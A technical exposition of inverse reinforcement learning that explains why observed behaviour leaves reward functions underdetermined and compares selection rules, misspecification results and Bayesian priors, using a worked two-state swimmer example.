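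This last step is an orthogonal projection, like dropping a perpendicular from a point to a plane. Projecting two points never moves them further apart, so the step does not amplify the error. The remaining amplification comes from converting an error in the policy to an error in its logarithm, which multiplies the squared error by a factor of $\log(1/\alpha)+2$, where $\alpha$ is the lowest probability that any candidate policy may give to an action. With $\alpha=0.001$, the factor is about 8.9.

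The factor of 8.9 is far smaller than the multiplier of 2,000 in the two-state example because Belomestny and colleagues average the error over states and actions in proportion to how often they occur. Suppose the person takes an action once in a thousand times and the observer estimates half that probability. The estimated log-probability is then off by 0.69, but this adds only about 0.0005 to the average squared error. The bound can therefore hold even when the observer poorly estimates how much the person minds the things they rarely do.

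The speed of convergence depends on the number of dimensions. If a state consists of $d$ numbers, and $\beta$ measures how smoothly $Q$ varies with them (roughly, how many times it can be differentiated), the squared error falls as

$$N^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. With $\beta=2$, halving the error takes about 6 times as much data in one dimension and 128 times as much in ten. Belomestny and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. No method can guarantee a faster rate for all people with equally smooth $Q$ values, even if the observer already knows the shaping term.

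These results require the person to be noisily rational with a known discount factor and temperature. The person's state must also quickly become nearly independent of where they started, because otherwise successive choices repeat much of the same information. If this takes about $\tau$ steps, $N$ choices give roughly as much information as $N/\tau$ independent ones.

The most important assumption is the floor $\alpha$ on the action probabilities. In the smooth case, Belomestny and colleagues derive it from a limit on how far the $Q$ values of two actions in the same state can differ. With two actions at temperature 1, a limit of 6.9 corresponds to a floor of 0.001. The floor therefore limits in advance how strongly the person can prefer one action to another. If the person chose A 100 times out of 100, maximum likelihood would return a gap of 13.8, the edge of the permitted range. As with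 the imaginary choices, this number comes from an assumption about the person.

A penalty on the reward function can also provide stability. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves that the reward error is at most the policy error divided by the strength of a strongly convex penalty. But the proof assumes that the learned behaviour exactly matches the person's at the solution, which makes the slope of the penalty zero there. A strongly convex penalty has zero slope only at its minimum, so under this assumption the solution is the reward function that minimizes the penalty, regardless of who the person is.

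### When the behavioural model is wrong

Suppose the person's discount factor is 0.5 and the true gap is 2.77. If the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.9, the formula gives 1.54. The standard error falls from 0.28 after 100 choices to 0.03 after 10,000, so the observer becomes more certain of the wrong number.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for reward functions that are weighted sums of a fixed number of features, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations. If the behavioural model is correct and actions have deterministic outcomes, no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. If the model is wrong, the estimate converges just as fast, but to the weights that fit best under the wrong model.

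A softmax model can fit the observed behaviour perfectly even when the person does not decide in the way it assumes, because the softmax formula fits any policy that gives every action a positive probability. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) distinguishes this behavioural misspecification from statistical misspecification, where the candidate policies are too limited to match the observed one. A richer set of candidate policies can correct statistical misspecification.

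Assuming the wrong temperature in the behavioural model does little harm, because it only rescales the inferred rewards. Skalse and Abate (2023) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this rescaling preserves the ranking of policies, however large the error. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on the same rescaling, but its theory excludes people who never vary their choices.

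In the two-state example, the wrong discount factor also leaves the ranking unchanged, since gaps of 1.54 and 2.77 both put A above B. The size of the gap matters only if a machine must weigh the pool against something else, such as the cost of heating it. When rewards arrive at different times, however, a wrong discount factor can change the ranking. Suppose someone is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and another ten steps away. The later reward is worth 2.87 on arrival if their discount factor is 0.9, but only 1.22 if it is 0.98. An observer who assumes 0.9 will therefore rank it above an alternative worth 2 that arrives at the same time, while one who assumes 0.98 will rank it below.

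### How large the errors can become

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study the worst errors that remain when the observer knows the policy exactly. They measure these errors with the same distance used in the earlier results on changed environments. The distance ranges from 0 for reward functions that rank all policies the same way to 1 for those that rank them in opposite orders. Comparing reward values directly would not work, because a reward function and its double can have very different values but rank all policies the same way, while a very small reward function and its negative have similar values but rank all policies in opposite orders.

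Their distance standardizes each reward function before comparing them. From all the functions that differ from $R$ only by potential shaping, or by moving reward between possible next states without changing the average, it takes the one with the smallest sum of squares. Dividing this function by its length (the square root of that sum) gives the standardized function $s(R)$. The distance is then

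$$d(R_1,R_2)=\tfrac12\,\|s(R_1)-s(R_2)\|$$

Skalse and Abate say that functions at a distance of 0.5 are nearly at right angles, but their formula gives 0.71 for a right angle and 0.5 for 60 degrees.

The distance between the inferred and true reward functions also limits the harm from using the inferred one. If a machine switches to a policy that scores at least as high as the old one under the inferred reward function, the loss under the true reward function is at most a constant times the distance, where the loss is measured as a share of the difference between the best and worst possible totals.

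With this measure, Skalse and Abate prove that a behavioural model is robust to small changes in the policy exactly when distant reward functions always lead to clearly different policies. They also prove that no continuous behavioural model has this property if every reward function is a candidate. For any perturbation size and any distance below 1, there are two reward functions that are further apart than that distance but whose policies differ by less than the perturbation. In the two-state example, the person chooses A 50.1% of the time when the gap is 0.008 and 49.9% of the time when it is −0.008, although the distance between the two reward functions is 1.

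That case is not very worrying, because someone with a gap of 0.008 hardly cares which state they are in. But excluding small reward functions does not help, because a large one can consist almost entirely of shaping. The swimmer who gains 501 from every dive and loses 499 from every moment in the water has large rewards, but only a difference of 1.39 affects their behaviour. If that difference were 0.004 or −0.004, the rewards would still be large, and the policies for those two values would be almost the same.

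If the observer assumes a discount factor that is even slightly wrong, they also cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 in any world where actions affect what happens next. The same holds for any error in the transition probabilities. Both theorems cover the optimal and noisily rational models, and both depend on the variation among compatible rewards that also makes changed environments a problem. For example, the rewards of 501 and −499 fit the observed 80% at a discount factor of 0.5 but favour B at 0.51.

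### When the errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They measure error in the reward function, which they describe with a few parameters, as the squared difference between the inferred and true parameters. They measure error in the behavioural model with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

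Hong and colleagues also describe a worst case in which actions are continuous and a person follows the assumed model almost exactly, but the observer's parameter error is still more than half the maximum. In their example, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and the person prefers low numbers but is also irrationally attracted to a tiny interval around 1. The interval is so narrow that the attraction hardly changes the person's overall behaviour. If the observer sees only one action and it happens to be 1, the observer will infer a preference for high numbers. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias has to coincide exactly with the recorded actions.

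Hong and colleagues' positive result requires *strong log-concavity*, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount $c$. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most $2/c$ times the average divergence between the person's real policy and the assumed one. Roughly, an action that has become less attractive as a reward rises must not become attractive again as the reward rises further. The condition fails in their small grid example, because moving up is best when the parameter is below 4 or above 6 but not in between.

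In the two-state example, strong log-concavity requires a positive lower bound on the action probabilities. The curvature is $\gamma^2p(1-p)$, so $c$ depends on the most extreme behaviour the observer considers possible. If $p$ must lie between 20% and 80%, $2/c$ is 50. If $p$ can range from 0.1% to 99.9%, $2/c$ is about 8,000. The condition fails if $p$ can be arbitrarily close to 0 or 1.

Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence caused by a person's mistaken beliefs about transitions or by a different discount factor. Both bounds are proportional to the size of the mistake, but the constants are large. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the bound is 500. For comparison, the divergence between choosing A 80% of the time and choosing it half the time is about 0.19.

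The experiments are therefore better evidence that the errors can stay small. In one set, simulated people crossed a grid towards a goal of unknown value, and could stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. Some underestimated how often their moves would go astray, and others were short-sighted. The error in the inferred value of the goal grew less than proportionally with the divergence. In another experiment, ten people played Lunar Lander, a game where the player lands a spacecraft on a pad, and the observer had to infer where the pad was. The players often crashed before reaching it because they misjudged gravity. As the observer's model moved from near-optimal play towards how people actually played, the error in the pad's location fell steadily. Skalse and Abate cite similar experiments by Chan and colleagues, in which wrong models led to large errors that shrank as the models improved.

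### Why the two sets of results differ

The main difference is that Hong and colleagues assume that only one set of parameters best fits the person's behaviour. Their experiments are designed to meet this assumption, because the observer infers only one number, such as the value of the goal or the position of the pad. Skalse and Abate allow the observer to choose any compatible reward function, and one bad pair of true and inferred functions is enough to break their guarantee. The two-state example illustrates both results. With a state-only reward, changing the assumed discount factor from 0.50 to 0.51 changes the gap from 2.77 to 2.72. Without that restriction, the same change can reverse the ranking of the two states.

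A fixed rule for choosing among compatible functions can prevent such reversals. The rule $r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a|s)$ makes the value function zero everywhere, so it produces the observed policy whatever the discount factor and transition probabilities are. If the person is noisily rational, an observer who always uses this rule will rank policies correctly in the person's current environment, even if the observer has the wrong discount factor and transition probabilities. But the observed policy already determines that ranking, and in a new environment this rule can fail like any other.

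The measures of error also differ. Mistaking a gap of 0.008 for one of −0.008 is the largest possible error by Skalse and Abate's distance, but a negligible one by Hong and colleagues' squared difference. Skalse and Abate's distance suits a machine that will optimize only the inferred reward function. The squared difference gives less weight to mistakes about things that hardly matter to the person, but it can also be small when two reward functions disagree about every choice.

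Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the candidate reward functions could avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true one remains among the candidates. But a stable inference doesn't show that the candidates include the true reward. For example, the swimmer loves diving in, hates climbing out and is indifferent to the water, but an observer who assumes a state-only reward will infer that being in the pool is worth 2.77 to this person. That inference is false, even though it is unique, fits the behaviour exactly and barely changes with small errors in the data.

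## Penalties and conventions that select one reward function

To pick one reward function from the compatible set, an observer has to add a rule that does not come from the person's behaviour. In the two-state example, with a discount factor of 0.5 and a temperature of 1, apart from a constant shift, every such rule amounts to choosing $d$, how much better off the person is in A than in B. The common rules all select reward functions that fit the swimmer's behaviour perfectly, but they give different values of $d$ and therefore different forecasts when the pool changes.

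### What entropy regularization does

The word "regularization" causes some confusion in this field because it refers to two different things. Tikhonov's penalty acts on the unknown cause, so it helps to choose between candidate answers. Entropy regularization, the machine learning explanation of noisy choice, acts on the policy. It assumes that the person earns a bonus for spreading out their choices, so each reward function has exactly one best policy, which changes smoothly with the rewards. This makes the forward problem well behaved, but Belomestny and colleagues stress that it does not make the reward function unique.

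The usual objective of maximum entropy IRL shows why. Let $J(r,\pi)$ be the total reward plus entropy bonuses that policy $\pi$ earns under reward function $r$, and let $\pi_E$ be the observed policy. The method looks for the $r$ that maximizes

$$J(r,\pi_E)-\max_{\pi}J(r,\pi)$$

This difference is never positive, and it is zero exactly when the observed policy is optimal for $r$. Every reward function in the compatible set therefore scores zero, so the objective does not distinguish between them.

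Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020) extend the approach to other bonuses in *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that with such a bonus, a constant reward function no longer explains every policy, but potential shaping can still change the reward function without changing the optimal policy.

Changing the bonus does change the behavioural model. Their main alternative to the usual Shannon entropy is Tsallis entropy, which in its simplest form makes the gap in $Q$ between two actions equal to twice the difference in their probabilities. Someone who chooses A 99.9% of the time then has a preference 1.7 times as strong as someone who chooses it 80% of the time, compared with 5 times as strong under the softmax formula. The choice of entropy affects how strong a preference the observer infers from near-certain behaviour, but it gives no information about $d$.

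### Large margins and small rewards

Ng and Russell's rule from 2000 was designed for people who behave optimally. It selects the reward function that makes the observed action beat the next-best one by as much as possible, less a penalty on the size of the rewards:

$$\sum_s\Bigl[Q(s,\pi(s))-\max_{a\neq\pi(s)}Q(s,a)\Bigr]-\alpha\sum_s|r(s)|$$

A cap on each reward limits how large the margins can get. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, compare the rule to opportunity cost in economics, the value of the best alternative a person gives up.

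Suppose the swimmer always chooses A and the reward depends only on the state. The margin in each state is then half of $r(\text{A})-r(\text{B})$, so the two margins sum to the full difference. If $\alpha$ is below 1, the best solution sets A's reward to the cap and B's to minus the cap. If $\alpha$ is above 1, both rewards are zero. The solution is unique except when $\alpha$ is exactly 1, but its size depends only on the cap and the penalty. The method therefore infers the same reward for someone who slightly prefers the water as for someone who cares about nothing else.

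Under noisy rationality, maximizing the margin has no effect. The policy fixes the gap between the two $Q$ values at 1.39, so every reward function in the compatible set has the same margins. Only the penalty on size can select one of them, and the result depends on how the observer measures size. Minimizing the sum of absolute values gives rewards of 0.92 for staying in A, −0.92 for staying in B, and zero for moving in either direction, so $d$ is 0.92. Minimizing the sum of squares spreads the rewards over all four actions and gives a $d$ of 0.55.

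Belomestny and colleagues use a version of the second rule. Writing $r_v$ for the compatible reward function with value function $v$, they choose the $v$ that minimizes

$$\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,r_v(s,a)^2$$

where $\rho(s,a)$ is the share of the time that the person spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. The solution always exists and is unique, because different functions $v$ give different rewards and a sum of squares has a single lowest point on a flat set. The rule is also stable, because it is the projection described in the previous section.

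Because of the weights, the inferred reward function can depend on the person's habits. Staying in A makes up 64% of the swimmer's record and staying in B only 4%, so a large reward for staying in A is penalized sixteen times as heavily as an equally large one for staying in B. In this example the weights don't matter, because they lower all four rewards by about 0.5 and leave $d$ at 0.55.

Under this rule, the observer prefers the explanation of someone's behavior in which they care least, but a small reward function is not obviously more likely than a large one. Belomestny and colleagues also describe a variant that uses knowledge about the task. The observer lists features that might matter to the person and picks the compatible reward function closest to some weighted sum of them. The remaining distance measures how much of the reward the features cannot express. If the features record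 only whether the swimmer is in the water, the distance is zero and the chosen reward depends only on the state.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

If we assume that people care only about where they are, not what they do there, the swimmer gets a reward of 2.77 for being in A and 0 for being in B, so $d$ is 2.77. Unlike the penalties on size, this assumption can be contradicted by the data, because some policies have no compatible reward function that depends only on location. The assumption therefore helps make the solution unique, but it can also leave no solution.

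Restricting the reward to states does not always make it unique either. Kang gives the exact condition under which behaviour determines a state-only reward up to a constant. The condition is that no function of the state, except a constant, has the same expected value at the next step whichever action the person takes. The two-state example meets this condition, because staying and moving lead to different states. Now consider someone whose days and nights alternate whatever they do. A function that is 1 by day and 0 by night has the same expected value after every action, so the condition fails. The observer can learn which daytime activities this person prefers, but not whether they prefer days to nights, because none of their choices affects how many of each they get.

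Adversarial IRL, a machine learning method from 2017, tries to learn the split between reward and shaping from data. It trains a classifier to distinguish the person's behaviour from that of an imitating program. The classifier scores each step from $s$ to $s'$ by

$$g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$$

in the hope that $g$ will capture the reward and $h$ the shaping. Kang shows that when the imitation is perfect, the whole score equals the logarithm of the person's policy, which an observer could have found by counting choices. Separating $g$ from $h$ then takes four further conditions: the true reward depends only on the state, actions have certain outcomes, the states are sufficiently connected, and training reaches an exact equilibrium. If any of these fails, the ambiguity returns. The method's elaborate training procedure contributes nothing to uniqueness, which comes from the assumption about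 the reward and from the structure of the world.

### Fixing the reward of one action

Econometricians usually treat the reward of one action in each state as known, typically zero. In Kang's version of a well-known bus maintenance model, a depot manager decides when to replace an engine. The observer knows the reward for replacing the engine in advance and only has to infer the rewards for keeping it.

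Let $a_s$ be the chosen action in state $s$, known as the anchor. Its reward is zero, so its $Q$ value is just the discounted value of wherever it leads. Under the softmax formula, the same $Q$ value is also $V(s)+\lambda\log\pi(a_s|s)$. Setting the two equal gives

$$V(s)=\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a_s)\,V(s')-\lambda\log\pi(a_s|s)$$

$V$ is the only unknown in this equation, which has exactly one solution. The observer can then substitute $V$ into the formula for the compatible set to compute the rewards.

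If moving is the anchor in both states of the example, the equations are $V(\text{A})=0.5\,V(\text{B})+1.61$ and $V(\text{B})=0.5\,V(\text{A})+0.22$. Solving them gives 2.29 for A and 1.37 for B, so $d$ is 0.92. This reward function is also the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. If staying is the anchor, the values are 0.45 for A and 3.22 for B, so $d$ is −2.77, which gives the reward function of the swimmer who loves diving in and hates climbing out.

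The anchor does not limit which behaviour the model can fit, so Kang calls it a normalization and not a restriction. But it fixes one reward in each state, and only a shift common to all states is as harmless as a change of units. Setting the reward for moving to zero in both states implies that the swimmer finds diving in exactly as pleasant as climbing out. Van der Laan and colleagues suggest choosing the anchor using knowledge of the subject. For instance, it may be reasonable to assume that someone who declines every option gets an immediate reward of zero.

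They also generalize the method by fixing the average reward in each state under some reference policy. Requiring the rewards in each state to add up to zero is a special case, which gives the swimmer a $d$ of zero. If the observer also has reports from people following the reference policy on how rewarding their actions were, the averages can come from those reports, so that the rule is based on evidence and is no longer just a convention.

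Fixing an anchor makes the reward function unique without ruling out a solution. The solution's stability depends on the discount factor and on how often the anchor action is chosen. If every log-probability is off by at most $\varepsilon$, the inferred rewards at temperature 1 are off by at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is $4\varepsilon$ at a discount factor of 0.5 and $200\varepsilon$ at 0.99. A rarely chosen anchor leads to larger errors because its log-probability is hard to estimate and affects the inferred rewards of every other action.

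### The log-policy reward

The simplest rule is to take $r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a|s)$, which sets the value function to zero everywhere. This reward is unique, and Jeon and colleagues' method is designed to find it when the bonus is Shannon entropy. In the two-state example, $d$ is zero, so the swimmer is equally well off in the water and beside it.

This reward function reproduces the observed policy whatever the transitions are, so it is of little use for predicting how people will respond to change. It always predicts that they will do in each state what they did before, and the observer could get the same prediction by copying the policy.

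### Rewards that change over time

All these rules assume that the person's reward function stays the same. If it can change at every step, the ambiguity is greater. Shehab and colleagues propose two ways to limit it, one of which is to choose the compatible sequence of reward functions with the fewest changes.

Suppose the pool is about to close for good and the swimmer has a fixed number of choices left. A swimmer who likes being in the water, one who cares only about which option they choose, and one who loves the dive itself all choose the pool 80% of the time until the last choice. Only the immediate reward matters on the last choice, so the swimmer who likes being in the water is indifferent and chooses the pool 50% of the time. The one who cares only about which option they choose still chooses it 80% of the time, and the one who loves the dive chooses it 94% of the time.

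The share's drop to 50% could mean that the swimmer likes being in the water, or that the swimmer valued choosing the pool and lost interest just before the last choice. The rule selects the first explanation because only the second requires the reward function to change. If the reward function never changes, the approaching deadline determines the value of $d$.

Shehab and colleagues prove that a fairly simple algorithm finds the fewest reward changes needed to explain the behavior. It starts at the final step and works backwards, extending the current period for as long as a single reward function can explain it. They tested the algorithm on a simulated person in a grid of 25 squares whose rewards changed five times in 50 steps. It found all five changes when given the exact policy or 8 million recorded trajectories, but only 3.5 on average from 1 million trajectories and 1.1 from 200,000.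 With limited data, the rule therefore makes people appear more constant than they are. That may be a sensible default, but the apparent constancy comes from the rule rather than the data.

Their other proposal is to explain the changing rewards with as few features as possible. For example, someone might explore, become thirsty and look for water, and finally head home. Two fixed features, water and home, can describe these rewards if their weights change over time. If the rewards at each step form the columns of a table, the smallest number of features that can explain them is the table's rank. Minimizing the rank is hard, so the method instead minimizes the sum of the table's singular values, which is tractable.

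To test the results in new surroundings, Shehab and colleagues inferred rewards in an open grid and used them in one with walls and in another with "sticky" squares that are hard to leave. They scored each method by the log-likelihood it gave to the behaviour that the true rewards would produce, where higher is better:

| Rewards used | Grid with walls | Sticky grid |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards | −1.250 | −1.222 |
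| Fewest features | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Best of two earlier methods | −1.324 | −1.278 |

The method came close to the true rewards in both grids, but the researchers had built those rewards from exactly two features, so the method's central assumption was correct. The experiment shows that a correct assumption helps rewards carry over to a new environment, but not that people's values have this structure.

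### Five forecasts for one changed pool

A single change to the pool shows how much the observer's forecast depends on the rule. Suppose the swimmer gets in and out with a hoist that has two buttons, marked "stay" and "move". An electrician crosses the wires, so "stay" now takes the swimmer to the other state and "move" keeps them where they are. The swimmer knows about the change, and the observer wants to forecast how much time the swimmer will spend in the pool.

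Set the reward for "stay" in B to zero, as before. The other rewards are then $1.39+0.5d$ for "stay" in A, $d$ for "move" in A, and $1.39-0.5d$ for "move" in B. After the change, the swimmer goes to A by pressing "move" in A or "stay" in B. In both cases, the immediate reward for going to A exceeds the reward for going to B by $0.5d-1.39$, which may be negative. Since the odds are the same from both states, the values of the two states differ by as much as the rewards for going to B from each of them, which is again $d$. After discounting, this adds another $0.5d$ in A's favour. The $Q$ values therefore differ by $d-1.39$, and the softmax formula gives

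$$P(\text{A})=\frac{e^{d}}{e^{d}+4}$$

| Rule | "Stay" in A | "Move" in A | "Move" in B | "Stay" in B | $d$ | Forecast time in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward depends only on the state | 2.77 | 2.77 | 0 | 0 | 2.77 | 80% |
| "Move" fixed at zero | 0.92 | 0 | 0 | −0.92 | 0.92 | 39% |
| Least squares, unweighted | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.28 | −0.83 | 0.55 | 30% |
| Log-policy | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.22 | −1.61 | 0 | 20% |
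| "Stay" fixed at zero | 0 | −2.77 | 2.77 | 0 | −2.77 | 1.5% |

Before the change, all five reward functions predicted that the swimmer would spend 80% of the time in the water. A reward for being in the water still predicts 80%, because the swimmer learns the new buttons. The log-policy reward predicts that the swimmer will keep pressing the same buttons, which now put them in the water only 20% of the time. If the reward for "stay" is fixed at zero, pressing "move" beside the pool gives a reward of 2.77. That button now keeps the swimmer beside the pool, so they can collect the reward at every step and almost never go in. Since $d$ can be any number, every forecast strictly between 0% and 100% follows from some compatible reward function.

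The lowest forecasts look absurd because the reward functions behind them attach value to the buttons. Someone who loves diving in would not go on pressing a button that no longer takes them into the water. If the reward depended only on the state the person leaves and the state they reach, crossing the wires would only rename the actions, and every compatible reward function would predict 80%. The observer therefore decides what the reward can depend on before choosing a selection rule, and here that decision matters as much as the rule. Swimmers with different reward functions would still respond differently to changes that do more than rename the actions, such as the net over the pool in the earlier example.

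### Averaging over the compatible set

When the candidates disagree this much, an observer might prefer not to commit to one of them. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) argue that picking an arbitrary compatible reward function is optimistic, since it works well only if the guess is right, while preparing for the worst one can be too conservative and is hard to compute. Their compromise is to follow the policy with the lowest average regret over the compatible set.

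Minimizing average regret is the same as planning with the average reward function, or *centroid*. Regret is the best achievable total reward minus the policy's own total. The best achievable total doesn't depend on which policy the machine follows, so only the policy's own total matters. That total is a weighted sum of rewards, so its average over many reward functions equals the total under their average.

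The compatible set is unbounded, so Lazzati and Metelli have to average over a bounded part of it, the reward functions whose value function stays between $-C$ and $C$ in every state. For a noisily rational person, each of these is the log-policy reward plus a shaping term that depends on the value function $v$. When $v$ is spread evenly between $-C$ and $C$, its average is zero, so the shaping terms average out. The centroid is therefore the log-policy reward again, apart from its scale.

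Lazzati and Metelli chose these bounds to avoid a bias in earlier work, which gave equal weight to all reward functions whose entries lie between −1 and 1. They prove that this weighting can make some policies more probable than others before the observer has seen any behaviour, whereas their own bounds make all policies of interest equally probable. They add that this equality may not hold in the new environment where the machine will use the result.

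In the two-state example, the forecast depends heavily on the bounds. Lazzati and Metelli's bounds give a forecast of 20%. If the observer instead averages over compatible reward functions with entries between $-C$ and $C$, the average of $d$ approaches 0.92 and the forecast approaches 39% as $C$ grows. Averaging therefore still requires a convention for choosing the bounds. Bounds centred on zero imply that the swimmer is equally likely to be better off in the water or beside it, and nothing in the swimmer's behaviour supports that.

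For a person who acts optimally, the centroid gives 1 to the observed action and 0 to all others in every state the person visits. This is the same reward function as in Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy pair, which they meant as a description that nobody would accept. Lazzati and Metelli derive it as the best average when nothing else is known. The two views are compatible because an observer who makes no assumptions about what people want has little evidence besides what they did.

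Lazzati and Metelli's simulations involve much the same change as the hoist. An expert moves around a grid of 100 squares using arrow buttons, and in the new environment each arrow has the opposite effect. In one test the expert walks right for a few steps and then stops. The policy based on the centroid closely resembled one that reproduces the expert's mix of states and actions as nearly as the new environment allows. Lazzati and Metelli say both are meant to "re-play" the expert's actions. But if the expert was trying to reach something on the right, replaying the actions leads away from it. The simulations compare the new behaviour with the old and do not test whether the new behaviour would satisfy the expert.

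The danger is greater when a machine plans with the centroid on someone's behalf, because Lazzati and Metelli's method then looks for the exact optimum. With the crossed wires, the optimal plan under the log-policy reward is to press "stay" once if the swimmer is in the pool, and "move" from then on. This would permanently keep the swimmer out of the water, where they used to spend 80% of the time. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that earlier researchers had found that this reward function could fail in new environments, and had therefore added further assumptions.

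### Predictions that do not depend on the rule

Econometricians have faced the same problem for longer, because the main purpose of their models is to predict the effects of policies that nobody has tried. Myrto Kalouptsidi, Paul Scott and Eduardo Souza-Rodrigues showed in 2021 that only some of these predictions depend on the choice of normalization. Van der Laan and colleagues explain that a prediction needs no normalization if it is the same under every compatible reward function.

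Removing an option passes the test. Van der Laan and colleagues mention taking an option off a platform or restricting a menu of medical treatments. Suppose someone takes away the pool's ladder, so that a swimmer who goes in has to stay in. For someone standing beside the pool, every reward function in the compatible set predicts a 78% chance of going in at each step. This is slightly below the original 80% because going in now means giving up the chance to leave. The swimmer who likes the water and the one who likes only the dive would go in equally often, though for different reasons.

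The compatible reward functions give the same forecast after an option disappears because the shaping terms still cancel along the remaining paths, as long as the transitions and the discount factor stay the same. Van der Laan and colleagues show that the forecasts also agree when the temperature changes, so an observer can predict how the swimmer would behave when choosing more decisively. By the same reasoning, adding a known amount to some of the rewards preserves this agreement. If an attendant gave the swimmer an extra 1.39 units of reward for every choice of B, each compatible reward function would predict an even split between the pool and the side.

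Predictions generally fail the test when the transitions or the discount factor change, as with the crossed wires. If the swimmer instead becomes more patient, with the discount factor rising from 0.5 to 0.9, the forecast is 92% with a state-only reward, 80% with the log-policy reward and 57% with "stay" fixed at zero.

An analyst can start by repeating the calculation with a different anchor. If the two forecasts differ, as 39% and 1.5% do for the crossed wires, the result depends on the convention. Agreement between two anchors is encouraging but does not prove that every compatible reward function gives the same forecast.

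The Danish car-tax study that Rawat and Rust describe is close to the favourable case, because a tax changes the cost of buying a car by a known sum. The economists still had to work out how much buyers value a krone and how the market would adjust. If cars wore out more slowly, the transition probabilities would change, and predictions of what owners would do could depend on which action's reward the economists had set to zero.

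## Priors over values and decisions under the remaining uncertainty

An observer who cannot tell which compatible reward function is right could use Bayesian IRL, which keeps them all and gives each a probability. If the prior is a proper probability distribution, this method gives exactly one answer for any data the model allows. But that answer is a distribution over reward functions, and the prior determines its shape where behaviour is uninformative.

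### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat a person's recorded choices $D$ as evidence about the reward function $r$ and apply Bayes' theorem:

$$P(r\mid D)=\frac{P(D\mid r)\,P(r)}{P(D)}$$

Here $P(r)$ is the prior, the *likelihood* $P(D|r)$ is the probability that someone with reward function $r$ would have made these choices, and $P(r|D)$ is the resulting *posterior*. Their likelihood is the variant of noisy rationality in which the person evaluates the future as if they would act optimally. The posterior is too complicated to calculate directly, so their algorithm samples from it with a random walk through the possible reward functions that visits the more probable ones more often.

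They recommend different priors for different tasks. If the observer knows only the range of the rewards, the prior can be uniform over that range. If most states hardly matter, the prior can be a bell curve or a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. If the person is pursuing a goal, the prior can favour the two ends of the range, because a few states will be very good and the rest poor. For adventure games they built a prior that links the rewards of similar situations, because a locked door no longer matters once the player has the treasure.

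Any such prior has an equivalent penalty. Taking logarithms of Bayes' theorem gives

$$-\log P(r\mid D)=-\log P(D\mid r)-\log P(r)+\text{constant}$$

so the most probable reward function minimizes a misfit to the data plus a penalty, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the prior. A bell curve gives a penalty on squares, a Laplace distribution one on absolute values, and a uniform prior a cap on each reward. In the two-state example, with unlimited data, the most probable $d$ is therefore 0.55 under a bell-curve prior and 0.92 under a Laplace prior, the values that the two penalties on size selected earlier. Ramachandran and Amir prove that Ng and Russell's method from 2000 also returns the most probable reward function under a Laplace prior, if the observer knows the whole policy and it is optimal.

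Choi and Kim (2011) show in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that five earlier methods each return the most probable reward function for some prior and some measure of fit. Four correspond to a uniform prior and one to a Gaussian prior, so the methods differ mainly in how they measure fit.

Choi and Kim also tested what a good prior contributes. They drew a simulated expert's true rewards from a bell curve and gave some of the programs that curve as their prior. In a grid of 576 squares with 36 unknown reward weights, their program's error in the weights was 4.45 with a uniform prior and 0.83 with the true one. The resulting policies were about equally good, falling short of the expert's by 0.13 and 0.16 respectively, so the prior's extra information about the rewards made no difference to behaviour in that grid. In most of the larger problems, the true prior improved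 the policies too.

Ramachandran and Amir prefer to summarize the posterior by its average reward function, because a posterior with several peaks has no single representative peak. Choi and Kim object that the average also includes reward functions that contradict the demonstrations. In their example, an expert on a chain of five states always tries to move right, towards a large reward at the far end. Even with a prior centred on the true rewards, the optimal policy for the average reward function chooses the wrong action in the first state, while the optimal policy for the most probable reward function chooses the correct action in every state.

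### What more data cannot change

In 1971 the statistician Dennis Lindley remarked that "unidentifiability causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach". San Martín and González (2010) cite this as a remarkable example of the controversy over the subject. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, agrees that the calculation always works with a proper prior, one whose probabilities add up to one, but warns that the data are uninformative about some quantities.

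To see why, split the unknown into a part $f$ that determines the probability of the data and a part $g$ that has no further effect on it. In IRL, $f$ is the policy and $g$ is the value function, the one number per state that the policy leaves open. Since $P(D|f,g)=P(D|f)$, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(g\mid f,D)=\frac{P(D\mid f,g)\,P(g\mid f)}{P(D\mid f)}=\frac{P(D\mid f)\,P(g\mid f)}{P(D\mid f)}=P(g\mid f)$$

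For any given policy, the observer's beliefs about $g$ are the same after a million observations as before the first.

*Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (Gustafson, 2020) illustrates the problem with an HIV survey in which 699 people tested negative, 52 tested positive and 36 results were missing. The share of positives among the missing results could be anything from none to all, so the rate in the sample is between 6.6% and 11.2%. If the prior for that share is uniform and independent of everything else, the posterior is also uniform, whatever the survey finds. A larger survey with the same proportion of missing results would not narrow the range.

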